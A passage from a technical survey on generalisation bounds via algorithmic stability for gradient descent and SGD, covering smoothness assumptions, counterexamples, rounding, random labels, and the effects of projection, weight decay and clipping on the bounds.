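Patel and Berahas (2022), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, show that gradient descent can diverge when β exists only locally. For any sequence of step sizes αₜ that shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum, such as c/t, they construct a one-variable loss that is bounded below. The loss has slope −1 at every point the run visits, so each step moves the parameter to the right by αₜ. Between two consecutive visited points, the loss dips slightly, then climbs over a hump and ends αₜ/2 higher. The parameter and the loss therefore both go to infinity, while the gradient norm at the visited points stays at 1.

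The magnitude of this loss's slope never exceeds about 1.5, so L is finite. But the loss has to turn from downhill to uphill and back within every step, so its curvature reaches at least 16/αₜ. This grows without bound as the steps shrink, so there is no global β. The loss is tailored to one step schedule and looks nothing like a neural network's, but it still rules out any theorem that gradient descent with shrinking steps converges under local smoothness alone. Patel and Berahas also prove that the gradients go to zero if the parameters stay bounded.

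A natural compromise lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ C₀ + C₁‖∇f(w)‖^ρ

Here ∇²f is the Hessian, and C₀, C₁ and ρ are constants. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary smoothness, and ρ = 1 gives (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, a common assumption in work on gradient clipping. Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, study two versions of this condition that don't use second derivatives. In ρ-order Lipschitz continuity, the gradient near each point w changes at a rate of at most C₀ + C₁‖∇f(w)‖^ρ. ρ-integrated Lipschitz continuity replaces ‖∇f(w)‖^ρ with the average of ‖∇f‖^ρ along the segment between two points. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent, and that for twice continuously differentiable losses ρ-order Lipschitz continuity is equivalent to the inequality above.

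They then show that both conditions fail for every ρ ≥ 0 in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions between their layers. The result holds for four or more layers of any width, with biases, a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss, on a dataset of two examples. A version with four layers of one weight each and no biases shows why. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−w₁w₂w₃w₄)). At the weights (1/k, 1, 1, k ln k), the curvature grows faster than any fixed power of the gradient norm as k increases. At k = 1,000 the gradient norm is 6.9 and the curvature is about 48,000. At k = 1,000,000 the gradient norm has only doubled, but the curvature is 4,000 times larger.

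The two middle weights stay at 1 throughout, so the same sequence also shows that no ρ works in the two-weight cross-entropy example. *Toward a Unified Theory of Gradient Descent under Generalized Smoothness* (2024) finds that the curvature of a two-layer network with log loss can grow as the square of the gradient, and recommends ρ ≥ 2 instead of ρ = 1. A larger exponent works at the points that paper considers, but not at Patel and Varner's.

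Replacing the gradient with the loss in the curvature bound does not work without further restrictions, because the loss falls to about 1/k along this sequence while the curvature goes to infinity. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) bounds the curvature by a constant plus a multiple of the excess loss for several kinds of network, but it requires the layers to be balanced, for example with equal norms, or adds a penalty on the squared weights. Patel and Varner advise proving a relaxed condition for the class of functions at hand before using it. A stability proof that assumes (L₀, L₁)-smoothness for a neural network therefore needs the same check as one that assumes a global β.

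### What holds on bounded sets

Local constants do exist. If a loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient and Hessian are bounded on every closed and bounded set of parameters. Constants that also hold for every example require bounded inputs and labels. For ½(ab − 1)² on the ball a² + b² ≤ R², the exact values are

L = R(1 + R²/2) and β = 1 + 3R²/2

At R = 2 these are 6 and 7, and at R = 10 they are 510 and 151. The stability bounds contain L squared, and the larger ball makes that factor about 7,000 times larger, so it is worth finding the smallest ball that one can justify. A ball is also convenient because it contains the segment between any two of its points, and the proof needs the constants to hold along those segments.

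For ReLU networks, a local L is still available, but a local β is not. *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) studies the generalised gradients that PyTorch and TensorFlow compute, which set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. For fully connected networks with bounded inputs, it proves that the loss is Lipschitz on every closed and bounded set of parameters, which gives a local L, and that the generalised gradients are bounded there. It also proves that the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, but that doesn't give a local β, because twin runs can be on opposite sides of a kink.

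We still need to prove that training stays in the set on every dataset that the stability notion covers. Projecting the parameters back into a ball after each step guarantees this, but it changes the algorithm.

### Why a measured constant is not a substitute

Using the largest gradient norm and curvature recorded during training as L and β has five problems. The first is that the values depend on when one measures, even within a single run. If a run on ½(ab − 1)² starts near zero with a = b, the largest absolute curvature falls from 1 to ½, then rises to 2 at the minimum. Alimisis and colleagues prove this pattern for the two-weight model in the limit of tiny steps, and observe the same fall and rise in a language model with 70 million parameters. Measuring throughout the run solves the timing problem but leaves the other four.

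**The twin run can leave the region the first run visits.** Suppose the differing example has left one run at a = b = 4.5 and its twin at a = b = 4.7, and both continue with steps of 0.1 on the shared loss ½(ab − 1)². The first run converges to a minimum, and its gradient norm never exceeds 123. The twin overshoots further at every step, and after four steps its weights exceed 10,000 in absolute value, which someone reading only the first run's log could not detect.

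**The proof needs constants that also hold at the points between the two runs.** The gradient of ½(ab − 1)² is zero at (0, 0), a saddle point, and at (1, 1), a minimum. Measuring the gradient only at these two points would give L = 0, but the losses there differ by ½. Measuring curvature only at two points can likewise underestimate β. In the ReLU example with a = 1, the largest curvature is 0 at b = −0.001 and about 1.6 at b = 0.001, but the change in gradient between the two points requires a β of about 500.

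**Uniform stability covers every dataset.** At a = b = 1, the example with label 1 has zero gradient. If labels can be as large as 100, a twin dataset may replace that example with one labeled 100, whose gradient norm at the same point is 140. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker point out that stability at one observed dataset does not directly bound the expected gap, which averages over all datasets, so trying every possible replacement in the observed dataset would not be enough. To get a bound, they take the largest stability value over all other datasets, after multiplying each value by e^(−k/√n), where k is the number of examples that differ from the observed dataset. At a failure probability of 0.01, the result must then be multiplied by about 5.2. Each stability value must also be a proven upper limit, which their method obtains by tracking every parameter vector that training could reach.

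**A constant computed from the data is random.** Suppose one example in 100,000 has a gradient norm of 1,000 and all others have at most 1. About 61% of training sets with n = 50,000 contain none of the rare examples, so the measured L is at most 1 and L² is too small by a factor of at least a million. Taking more measurements on the same training set doesn't help. Computing L from the data also breaks the proof that stability bounds the generalization gap, because that proof swaps a training example with a fresh one, which can change L. A valid argument can use a threshold fixed before seeing the data, provided it also bounds the probability that either run crosses it.

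In experiments on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker computed Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound from numerical estimates. The result was repeatedly below the true generalization gap. A value computed this way may still be useful for comparing training runs, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound on the gap.

### Generalisation without the constants

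A model can generalise well even when its loss has no global L or β. In the earlier problem of estimating a mean, the model can be written as a product of two weights, a and b, with loss ½(ab − z)². If training ends with ab equal to the mean of the n examples, the uniform stability and the expected gap are as small as before, because the loss depends only on ab. But the global L and β are infinite, so Hardt and colleagues' theorem gives no bound.

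Some proofs do not need both constants. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) uses on-average model stability to avoid assuming a finite L. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker assume neither constant. Their bound is finite whenever the verifier can confine the loss to a finite range over all the parameters that training could reach. However, the verifier overestimates this set, and the overestimate tends to grow with depth and training time, so the bound may become vacuous.

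## What smoothness alone cannot deliver

Even when a loss has finite L and β, the standard nonconvex bound is useful only if the step sizes shrink about as fast as 1/t. Lower-bound proofs construct losses on which training is as unstable as this bound allows, so any proof of a better bound must assume something that those losses lack.

### A quadratic that amplifies one example

Zhang and colleagues use a quadratic loss for which one can calculate the distance between twin runs exactly:

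f(w; x, y) = ½wᵀAw − y⟨x, w⟩

The matrix A sets the curvature and is the same for every example. Its smallest eigenvalue is −β, so the loss curves downwards along the corresponding unit eigenvector v. The shared examples have inputs x orthogonal to v. The example at position i has x = v in one dataset and x = −v in the other, with y = ½ in both.

Suppose SGD starts at w = 0. Neither run moves along v until SGD draws position i, which pushes the runs apart by αₜ. Every later step multiplies their distance by 1 + αₜβ, and every further draw of position i adds another αₜ. Since each step has a 1/n chance of drawing position i,

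E[δₜ] = (1 + αₜβ) E[δₜ₋₁] + αₜ/n

This is the growth recursion behind Hardt and colleagues' bound, but as an equation instead of an inequality. Its solution is

E[δ_T] = (1/(βn)) · ((1 + α₁β)(1 + α₂β)…(1 + α_Tβ) − 1)

The two runs are mirror images along v, so the quadratic terms cancel when we subtract their losses. On a test example with x = v and y = 1, the losses differ by the distance between the runs.

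For steps a/(0.99βt) with a < 0.1 and T > n, Zhang and colleagues' theorem is

γ_stab ≥ Tᵃ/(6n¹⁺ᵃ)

The theorem is true but weak. Its proof considers runs that draw position i within the first n steps, but counts growth only from step n onwards. This omits the earlier growth, which is largest when the draw comes early. For a = 0.09, n = 50,000 and T = 500,000, the theorem gives 0.000004, while the exact formula gives 0.0005 with the β that the proof uses. For step sizes a/(βt), the exact formula is of order Tᵃ/n, while the theorem has an extra factor of nᵃ in the denominator.

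Zhang and colleagues also give upper bounds with the same powers of T and n as the lower bound. They present these as an improvement on Hardt and colleagues' nonconvex bound (Theorem 3.12) whenever T^(a/(1+a)) is at most n. The version for shuffled data has the proof error described earlier, and the versions for independent draws fail too.

### The same instability with a bounded loss

Theorem 3.12 covers losses that are bounded and Lipschitz. The quadratic is neither, because along v the loss falls and the gradient grows without limit. In the published 2022 version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unbounded loss prevents a direct comparison.

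A small change to the earlier one-parameter model removes the problem. Let the shared examples have gradient −w for |w| ≤ 1, and let the differing example have gradient −1 in one dataset and +1 in the other. Between |w| = 1 and |w| = 2, all gradients shrink linearly to zero. Then L = β = 1, and each loss stays within a range of width 3.

Take w₀ = 0, steps of 1/(2t), and T = n = 1,000,000. If SGD first draws the differing example by step 62, the two runs end at least 2 apart. If the first draw comes at a later step t, they end about √(T/t)/t apart. Averaging over t gives a uniform stability of at least 0.00037, which one can compare with the upper bounds:

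| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Upper bound, Hardt and colleagues | 0.00043 |
| Uniform stability in this example | at least 0.00037 |
| Upper bound, Zhang and colleagues, independent draws, 2021 | 0.00022 |
| Upper bound, Zhang and colleagues, independent draws, 2022 | 0.000016 |
| Upper bound, Zhang and colleagues, shuffled data, 2021 | 0.000002 |

The last three values are below the true stability, so those bounds are false. Theorem 3.12 is valid, and its bound here is within about 15% of the true value. The results are similar for other values of a. Drawing the differing example within roughly the first T^(a/(1+a)) steps separates the runs completely, which contributes about T^(a/(1+a))/n to the uniform stability. The theorem has the same powers of T and n, so a better bound needs an assumption beyond finite L, β and M.

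### Constant steps

For a constant step α, the expected distance for the quadratic is exactly ((1 + αβ)^T − 1)/(βn). With α = 0.01, β = 10 and n = 50,000, it exceeds 1 after 138 steps, while the corresponding upper bound for L = 1 exceeds 1 after 131. Zhang and colleagues state a weaker exponential lower bound, γ_stab ≥ e^(aT/2)/n² for T > n and a constant step proportional to a. They conclude that proofs for deep learning need conditions other than smoothness.

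The conclusion is right, but the exponential lower bound cannot hold for a loss between 0 and 1, because stability is then at most 1. It also fails for large T when the loss is L-Lipschitz. With step size α, each run moves the parameters by at most αL per step, so after T steps the losses of the two models differ by at most 2αL²T, which grows only linearly in T.

Neural network losses usually have no global Lipschitz constant L, but they are non-negative, so they can't decrease forever as the quadratic does. From a flat ridge top where the loss is h, a slope with constant curvature −β reaches zero loss after a distance of √(2h/β), which is about 0.45 for h = 1 and β = 10. The theorem therefore doesn't predict exponential instability for a neural network.

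Bounded losses can still be as unstable as their range allows. In a version of the one-parameter model with L = 1 and β = 10, the shared gradient is −10w up to |w| = 0.1, has magnitude 1 from there to |w| = 0.5, and fades to zero by |w| = 0.6. The differing example keeps its gradient of ±1 up to |w| = 0.5 and then fades in the same way. Each loss has a range of at most 1.1.

With a constant step size of 0.01, the two runs end up on opposite sides of the ridge within 65 steps of the first draw of the differing example, and their losses on that example then differ by at least 1. The distance between the runs grows exponentially only during the first 25 of these steps. After one pass over 50,000 shuffled examples, the uniform stability is at least 0.998, while the trivial bound T/n is 1.

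The repairs in the next section, such as clipping gradients or confining the parameters, may supply constants that a neural network loss lacks. But the example shows that even modest values of L, β and M cannot by themselves give a useful uniform stability bound after a full pass with ordinary constant steps.

### Full-batch gradient descent on a ridge

Hardt and colleagues suspected that full-batch gradient descent, which has no burn-in, could be unstable on nonconvex losses, and Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, constructed an example. It has one weight w and the loss

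f(w; x, y) = (w²x² + wx − y)²

Half the shared examples are (x, y) = (−1, 1) and half are (−½, 1). Their average loss has a local minimum of 0.16 at w ≈ −0.70 and a higher one of 0.65 at w ≈ 1.69. It has a local maximum between them at w ≈ 0.598, where the losses on the two kinds of example have slopes of −0.49 and 0.49, which cancel.

The example that differs between the twin datasets tilts the ridge slightly to the left in one dataset and slightly to the right in the other. If gradient descent starts close enough to the top, it ends in a different valley for each dataset. On the example (−½, 1), the loss is about 0.28 in the left valley and 1.28 in the right one. Theorem 6.1 states that for every dataset size n, however large, there are twin datasets and an interval of starting points for which the losses differ by at least ½ after enough steps.

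The theorem covers step sizes up to 1, but its proof works only for smaller ones. The curvature is about 6.6 at the bottom of the left valley and 5.5 at the bottom of the right one, so gradient descent can settle in both only if the step size is below about 0.3.

The instability also depends on the starting point. The differing example has weight 1/n in the average loss, so replacing it moves the ridge top by an amount of order 1/n. A starting point drawn at random from a fixed interval rarely falls between the two ridge tops, so with small steps the expected difference in loss is again of order 1/n. The theorem thus rules out a useful bound that holds for every starting point, but allows one that averages over random starts.

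SGD can escape even the bad starting points. In Theorem 6.2, Charles and Papailiopoulos consider SGD with a step size of 1, started near the ridge top. With probability (n − 1)/n, the first example drawn is one that both datasets share. Both runs then make the same jump, to about 0.11 or 1.08, depending on the example. From either point, steps on both kinds of shared example move the runs towards the same valley. The runs reach the same minimum up to a difference of order 1/n, and the 1/n chance of drawing the differing example first adds a term of the same order, so the stability is O(1/n).

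The stated step size is a problem here too, because a second update with step size 1 can move the weight from 1.08 to 3.2, well past the right-hand valley. The argument works if the step size shrinks after the first update.

SGD benefits here because the shared examples have different gradients on the ridge, and this noise pushes both runs off it before the differing example matters. In the one-parameter model above, every shared gradient is zero at the starting point, so there is no such noise and SGD stays on the ridge until it draws the differing example. SGD with moderate steps is therefore not stable on every nonconvex loss. Charles and Papailiopoulos also find that gradient descent and SGD have comparable stability under the Polyak-Lojasiewicz (PL) condition, which excludes local minima that are not global.

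### Kinks

So far every loss has had a finite β. On a loss with kinks, convexity still limits how fast twin runs can move apart. If g and g′ are the gradients at the two runs' parameters w and w′, convexity gives ⟨g − g′, w − w′⟩ ≥ 0. Expanding the square, as in the smooth case, then leaves

δₜ² ≤ δₜ₋₁² + 4αₜ²L²

With a constant step size α, the squared distance grows by a fixed amount per step, so the distance grows like 2αL√T. Steps that draw the differing example add the usual term of order αLT/n.

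*Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* proves the matching lower bound using the maximum of many linear functions, plus a small linear term that depends on a single data point. This term makes each step of one run perpendicular to the run's current position. By Pythagoras, T such steps of length α carry it a distance of α√T. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/α²) dimensions.

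Because of the √T term, the stability bound is vacuous for n steps of size R/(L√n), where R is the radius of the region that contains the parameters. Taking n² steps, each much smaller, restores a useful bound. The expected loss of the trained model then exceeds the best achievable by order LR/√n, which is the optimal rate. For n = 50,000, n² steps means 50,000 passes over the data. Classical analysis, which doesn't use stability, gives the same rate after a single pass.

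Kinks are worse without convexity. Suppose every shared loss is −|w|, a shape that two ReLUs can produce, with the gradient set to zero at the kink as in standard software. The differing example has gradient +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other. Both runs start at w = 0 and stay there until SGD draws the differing example, which puts them on opposite sides of the kink. Each later step moves them 2αₜ further apart, however close they were.

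Even the 1/t schedule doesn't help here. With steps of c/t and one pass over shuffled data, the average final distance between the twin runs is exactly 2c for every n. For c = 0.1, their losses on a test example with slope 1 therefore differ by 0.2 on average. If the loss were smooth with β = 10 instead of having a kink, Theorem 3.12 would bound the difference by 0.004 at n = 50,000. A stability proof for ReLU networks therefore needs more than a finite L. It must also limit how often twin runs straddle a kink, or how much the gradient jumps there.

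### Rounding

Rounding can destabilise both full-batch gradient descent and SGD, even when the loss is convex and smooth. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (June 2026), the parameters are whole multiples of a spacing Δ, and the algorithm rounds each update to the nearest multiple.

The paper's counterexample for full-batch gradient descent has a single weight w and the linear loss −zLw, where z is 0 or 1. Suppose L = 1, the step size α and rounding interval Δ are both 0.01, and there are n = 50,000 examples. If exactly half the examples have z = 1, each update is 0.005 before rounding. The paper's rule rounds this tie down to zero, so the weight never moves. Changing one more example to z = 1 makes every update round up to 0.01. After 100 steps, the weights trained on the two datasets are 1 apart, whereas in exact arithmetic they would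 be 0.00002 apart. In general, the uniform stability of full-batch gradient descent over T steps can be as large as order ΔLT, regardless of n.

Most datasets are not this close to a rounding threshold. If z is the result of a fair coin toss, the probability of exactly 25,000 ones among 50,000 examples is about 0.0036, and for n examples the probability of an equal split shrinks like 1/√n. For data with two possible values, the paper proves that the generalisation gap is at most 2αL²T/√n and gives a distribution for which the gap has order T/√n. The gap therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, but the uniform stability does not, so uniform stability cannot prove the correct result even for such a simple loss.

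SGD is less sensitive to this problem because it rounds the gradient of one example at a time. In the counterexample, the two runs round the updates from shared examples identically and separate only when they draw the example that differs. With one parameter, the uniform stability of SGD with this rounding is of order T/n, as in exact arithmetic. With more parameters, the T² growth mentioned earlier is possible.

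Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the update is correct on average. Twin runs of full-batch gradient descent then get closer as n grows. But the random errors accumulate across coordinates, and the paper gives a loss for which the gap between the runs increases with the number of parameters. Neural networks usually train with floating-point numbers, whose spacing varies with their magnitude, so these rates don't carry over directly. A proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover a run in which rounding regularly determines whether a parameter moves.

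### Random labels

The strongest objection to uniform stability comes from an experiment rather than a constructed loss. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on image datasets with randomly assigned labels. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with real labels. On new examples with random labels they could do no better than chance, which for ten equally likely classes means an error rate of 0.9 and a generalisation gap of about 0.9.

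Uniform stability takes the worst case over all pairs of datasets that differ in one example, including those with random labels, so its value for a given training procedure does not depend on the user's labels. Since it bounds the expected generalisation gap for every data distribution, it must be at least 0.9 for any procedure that fits random labels in ten balanced classes. This lower bound still applies when the procedure trains on real labels and generalises well. Better constants cannot help, because any valid upper bound on uniform stability must also be at least 0.9.

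The argument also gives a practical test, which is to train on randomised labels with the same number of steps, step sizes and stopping rule as in the real run. If the network fits 40% of the random labels, its training error is 0.6 and the gap between training and test error is about 0.3. Apart from sampling error, any uniform stability bound on the error rate below 0.3 is then wrong for that procedure. The same test works for other bounded losses, using training and test loss on random labels.

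The objection does not apply to a procedure that stops before it can fit random labels. But a procedure with a small bound can barely memorise anything, on any dataset. In the earlier example with 1/t steps, the bound after ten passes was 0.013, so if the assumptions hold, SGD's training loss on random labels can on average be at most 0.013 below its expected loss.

The reply to the objection is to use a stability measure that depends on the data, such as on-average stability, which can be small for real labels and large for random ones. The constant-step example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the two versions of the differing example together have probability 1/n, and all other examples are of the shared kind. Replacing a shared example with a rare one can still change the trained model completely, so the uniform stability is at least 0.998. But the rare examples have little weight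 in the training loss or the expected loss, so the expected gap is at most 2.2/n, or 0.000044 for n = 50,000.

A data-dependent bound still needs a correct proof. Zhang and colleagues' data-dependent version of their nonconvex bound for shuffled data repeats the error in the original. A data-dependent bound also needs to use a quantity that differs between real and random labels. Lei and Ying, for example, bound stability by the losses along the training run, which fall more slowly when the network has to memorise random labels.

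## Restoring the constants by changing the training procedure

A neural network loss lacks a global L and β mainly because SGD does not stop the parameters, and with them the gradients, from growing. Practitioners already use projection to confine the parameters to a ball, weight decay to pull them towards zero, and clipping to shorten large updates. A bound that relies on any of these changes applies to the modified procedure, not to plain SGD.

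The nonconvex proof needs a constant in three places, and these modifications differ in which of them they supply.

| Modification | Size of an update | Spreading of twin runs by a shared update | Slope of the test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a ball | finite L | finite β, unless the loss has kinks | finite L |
| Weight decay at rate μ | no change | β − μ instead of β, if β exists | no change |
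| Clipping at norm C | C instead of L | no finite β in general | no change |

### Projection onto a ball

Projected SGD takes an ordinary gradient step, then rescales the parameters to norm R if their norm exceeds R. Every run then stays in the ball on every dataset, so the local constants from earlier apply. For the loss ½(ab − 1)² and R = 2, the constants are L = 6 and β = 7, and the loss is at most 4.5. The same values hold for ½(abx − y)² when the input x and label y are both between −1 and 1, so they cover every twin dataset made of such examples.

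The growth recursion survives only if projection never pushes two runs apart. Let p and p′ be the projections of u and u′. Since p is the point of the ball nearest to u, and p′ is the point nearest to u′,

⟨u − p, p − p′⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨u′ − p′, p − p′⟩ ≤ 0

Subtracting gives ‖p − p′‖² ≤ ⟨u − u′, p − p′⟩ ≤ ‖u − u′‖·‖p − p′‖, and dividing by ‖p − p′‖ gives the result. The argument works for any closed convex set. Hardt and colleagues extend it to proximal steps such as soft-thresholding, which moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount.

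With R = 2, n = 50,000, ten passes and step sizes of 1/(7t), the nonconvex bound is 0.19 for a loss that can reach 4.5. With R = 10, L is 510, β is 151 and the loss can reach 1,300. The same step sizes make the bound vacuous. Step sizes of 1/(151t) reduce it to 60, which is still far above the loss of any useful model.

Depth makes the choice of radius more delicate. For a chain of D weights whose product should equal 1, the exact constant on the ball is

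L = √D · sᴰ⁻¹(sᴰ + 1), with s = R/√D

For ten weights, the smallest ball that contains a point with zero loss has radius √10 ≈ 3.2, and L is 6.3 on that ball. Doubling the radius raises L to 1.7 million. The user also has to choose the radius R before seeing the data, without knowing how large it must be for the network to fit them well.

Projection removes neither the kinks of a ReLU network nor the need for steps that shrink about as fast as 1/t.

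### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay at rate μ changes the update to (1 − αμ)w − α∇f(w; z), which is a gradient step on the loss plus the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖². By the triangle inequality, the update's expansiveness is at most 1 + α(β − μ) when αμ ≤ 1, so the exponent q in the nonconvex bound falls from βc to (β − μ)c. L is still the gradient bound of the unpenalized loss, because weight decay shrinks the weights in both runs by the same factor even when the runs draw different examples.

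In the earlier example with L = 1, β = 10, c = 0.1 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, a decay rate of 5 lowers the bound from 0.013 to 0.0016. But image classifiers typically use a rate of about 0.0005, which only changes q from 1 to 0.99995.

Weight decay strong enough to make the loss convex can also keep the network from fitting the data. The penalised loss is convex once μ reaches β, because the curvature of the original loss is never below −β. In the two-weight example, the penalised loss has its minimum at ab = 1 − μ when μ is below 1. When μ is 1 or more, the only minimum is a = b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input.

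Weight decay can't create a finite β where none exists, because the penalty adds the same μ to every curvature and so leaves unbounded curvatures unbounded. At a = b = 10, a decay rate of 0.01 changes the curvatures of ½(ab − 1)² from −99 and 299 to −98.99 and 299.01. A rate this small also doesn't keep the parameters in a bounded region. With a = b and a step size of 0.1, training diverges from starting values above 4.583 without decay and above 4.581 with it. The threshold falls slightly because the penalty adds to the curvature that makes the steps overshoot.

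Hardt and colleagues also analyse dropout, which they model as setting a random part of each gradient to zero. If each coordinate is kept with probability ½, the average norm of an update falls to between 50% and 71% of its original value. This lowers a finite L but can't make an infinite L finite.

### Clipping

Clipping at norm C rescales any gradient with norm above C to norm C, so an update moves the parameters by at most αC. It does not limit the slope of the loss around the trained models, although Hardt and colleagues write that clipping "directly leads to a bound on the Lipschitz parameter L" in their theorems. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has slope 1,400 at a = b = 10, so two models 0.01 apart can differ by about 14 in loss, however small C was during training. Clipping therefore changes the factor L² in the bound to C·L, where L is still infinite.

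The clipping method also affects the proof. Rescaling gradients with norm above C to norm C projects them onto a ball, which never increases the distance between two gradients, so any finite β remains valid. Hardt and colleagues also count dropping examples with exceptionally large gradients as clipping, but dropping is discontinuous. If a shared example's gradient is just below the threshold in one run and just above it in another, the first run moves by almost αC and the second doesn't move, so a single shared example can separate two nearly identical runs.

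With mini-batches of m examples, most training code clips the average gradient of the batch. If individual gradients are unbounded, replacing one example can change the clipped average by as much as 2C instead of 2C/m. The average gain in distance per step is then 2αCm/n, which is 256 times the single-example value when m = 256. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging, as privacy-preserving training does, reduces this to 2αC/n.

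Clipping limits the distance the parameters travel to C Σₜ αₜ, so it can indirectly supply the missing constants if the step sizes have a small sum. With C = 1 and step sizes of 0.1/t, this limit is 1.37 after ten passes over 50,000 examples. A run that starts with norm at most 0.6 therefore stays in the ball of radius 2, where L = 6 and β = 7, without projection. The stability bound for the two-weight example is then 0.022, compared with 0.064 with projection instead of clipping and the same step sizes. With a constant step size of 0.01, the parameters can travel a distance of 500 in a single pass, and L is about 62 million on a ball of that radius.

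Published generalisation results for clipped SGD on nonconvex losses avoid the slope of the test loss in other ways:

- Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove stability bounds that allow gradient noise with infinite variance. They bound the difference between the gradients of the training loss and the expected loss, not the difference between the losses, and they assume a finite global β.
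- *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping* (2023) bounds how far the parameters travel and then covers the whole region that they can reach. The resulting guarantee is of order √(d/n) for d parameters. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 15.
- Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, use information theory instead of stability. In place of the slope, their bound has the average change in loss when one adds random noise to the trained parameters. They assume that the loss is bounded or has light tails.

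### Clipping when curvature grows with the gradient

Clipping could also supply a β for the updates if the curvature were large only where the gradient is large. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, mentioned earlier, expresses this:

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖

In *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the condition to experiments with recurrent networks and ResNets. They also trained GPT-2 language models and convolutional image classifiers, and found that a layer-by-layer version of the condition closely matched the curvature along the training path.

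Published work under this condition is mostly about the speed of optimisation, and no stability bound seems to use it. The short calculation below is therefore not a published theorem. Let G be the gradient norm at w, and consider how fast the clipped gradient changes as w moves.

- If G ≤ C, the clipped gradient is the gradient itself. It changes at a rate of at most L₀ + L₁G, which is at most L₀ + L₁C.
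- If G > C, the clipped gradient is (C/G)∇f(w). Its length is fixed, so only the part of the change perpendicular to the gradient remains, multiplied by C/G. The rate is at most (C/G)(L₀ + L₁G) = L₀C/G + L₁C, which is again at most L₀ + L₁C.

A clipped update therefore has expansiveness at most 1 + α(L₀ + L₁C), even if the loss has no global smoothness constant β. L₀ + L₁C replaces β in the bound, and with L₀ = L₁ = 5 it equals 10 for C = 1 and 55 for C = 10. The expansiveness bound and the cap of αC on each update together limit the distance between twin runs.

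The slope of the test loss is still missing, but Theorem 3.12 already assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some M, and under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness this is enough to bound the slope. Dvinskikh, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Localize, Restart, Accelerate*, use a version of the condition that compares gradients at points at most 1/L₁ apart. It implies that a step of −∇f(w)/(L₀ + L₁G) lowers the loss by at least G²/(2(L₀ + L₁G)). Since the loss starts at M or less and can't fall below zero,

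G ≤ L₁M + √(L₁²M² + 2L₀M)

For L₀ = L₁ = M = 1, the right-hand side gives a global L of 2.7, and the condition then gives a global β of 3.7. So a bounded loss that satisfies the condition has both constants even without clipping. Clipping at C = 1 lowers β to 2 for the updates and replaces L² = 7.5 with C·L = 2.7.

The condition fails for ½(ab − 1)², whose minima have zero gradient but unbounded curvature, so no finite L₀ works. Clipping doesn't help at these minima because there is no large gradient to clip. Cross-entropy also fails the condition, as Patel and Varner's deep linear networks show. Yu and colleagues took their measurements along paths that training actually followed, so the results support the condition only as a local assumption. Using it would also require a proof that both runs stay where it holds.

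### Homogeneous networks

In a homogeneous network, the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect which class the network predicts. Ma and colleagues use this to replace the weights w with their direction v = w/‖w‖, which lies on the unit sphere. If the network has no normalised layers and its inputs are bounded, the gradients on the sphere are also bounded.

For a label y of 1 or −1 and network output Φ(w; x), they use the loss

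f(w; x, y) = max(−yΦ(w; x), 0)

This is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one. If the network is H-homogeneous, so is the loss, and the gradient at w is ‖w‖^(H−1) times the gradient at v. One SGD step is then

wₜ₊₁ = ‖wₜ‖ · (vₜ − αₜ‖wₜ‖^(H−2) ∇f(vₜ; x, y))

The direction of the weights changes as if the step size were αₜ‖wₜ‖^(H−2). Ma and colleagues call this the effective step size and set it to about a/t for some constant a. If H is above 2 and the weights shrink during training, αₜ itself can be much larger than a/t.

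Their stability proof follows the directions of two twin runs. Every step has one addition to the usual recursion: after the update, the new vector has to be rescaled to length 1, and this spreads the directions slightly if the vector had become shorter. For a loss of at most M ≤ 1 on the sphere, the result in the notation used here is

gap on the sphere ≤ (1 + 1/q) · (4aL(L + κn))^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)) / n, with q = 2a(HM + β)

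The constant κ allows the loss to have kinks. On the sphere, the gradient of the loss must be within κ of the gradient of some β-smooth function. With H = 3, M = 1, L = 3, β = 10, κ = 0 and a = 1/26, q is 1 and the bound after ten passes over 50,000 examples is 0.033.

### Where steps of order 1/√t come from

For an H-homogeneous loss, ⟨w, ∇f(w)⟩ = H·f(w), so a small step on a misclassified example always shortens the weight vector. Suppose the training loss, evaluated at the direction vₜ, stays above ℓ₀/2 throughout training. Ma and colleagues show that if a is at least 2/(Hℓ₀) and the weights start with norm 1, the mean of ‖wₜ‖² is at most 1/(t + 1). The average step size αₜ is then at least of order t^((H−4)/2). This lower bound shrinks as 1/√t for H = 3, stays constant for H = 4, and grows as √t for H = 5.

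The direction still follows a 1/t schedule, so these larger steps don't move it faster. The step size also depends on the run. For H = 3, the procedure divides a/t by the current weight norm. The theorem states that suitable random step sizes exist, but doesn't cover every fixed schedule of order 1/√t.

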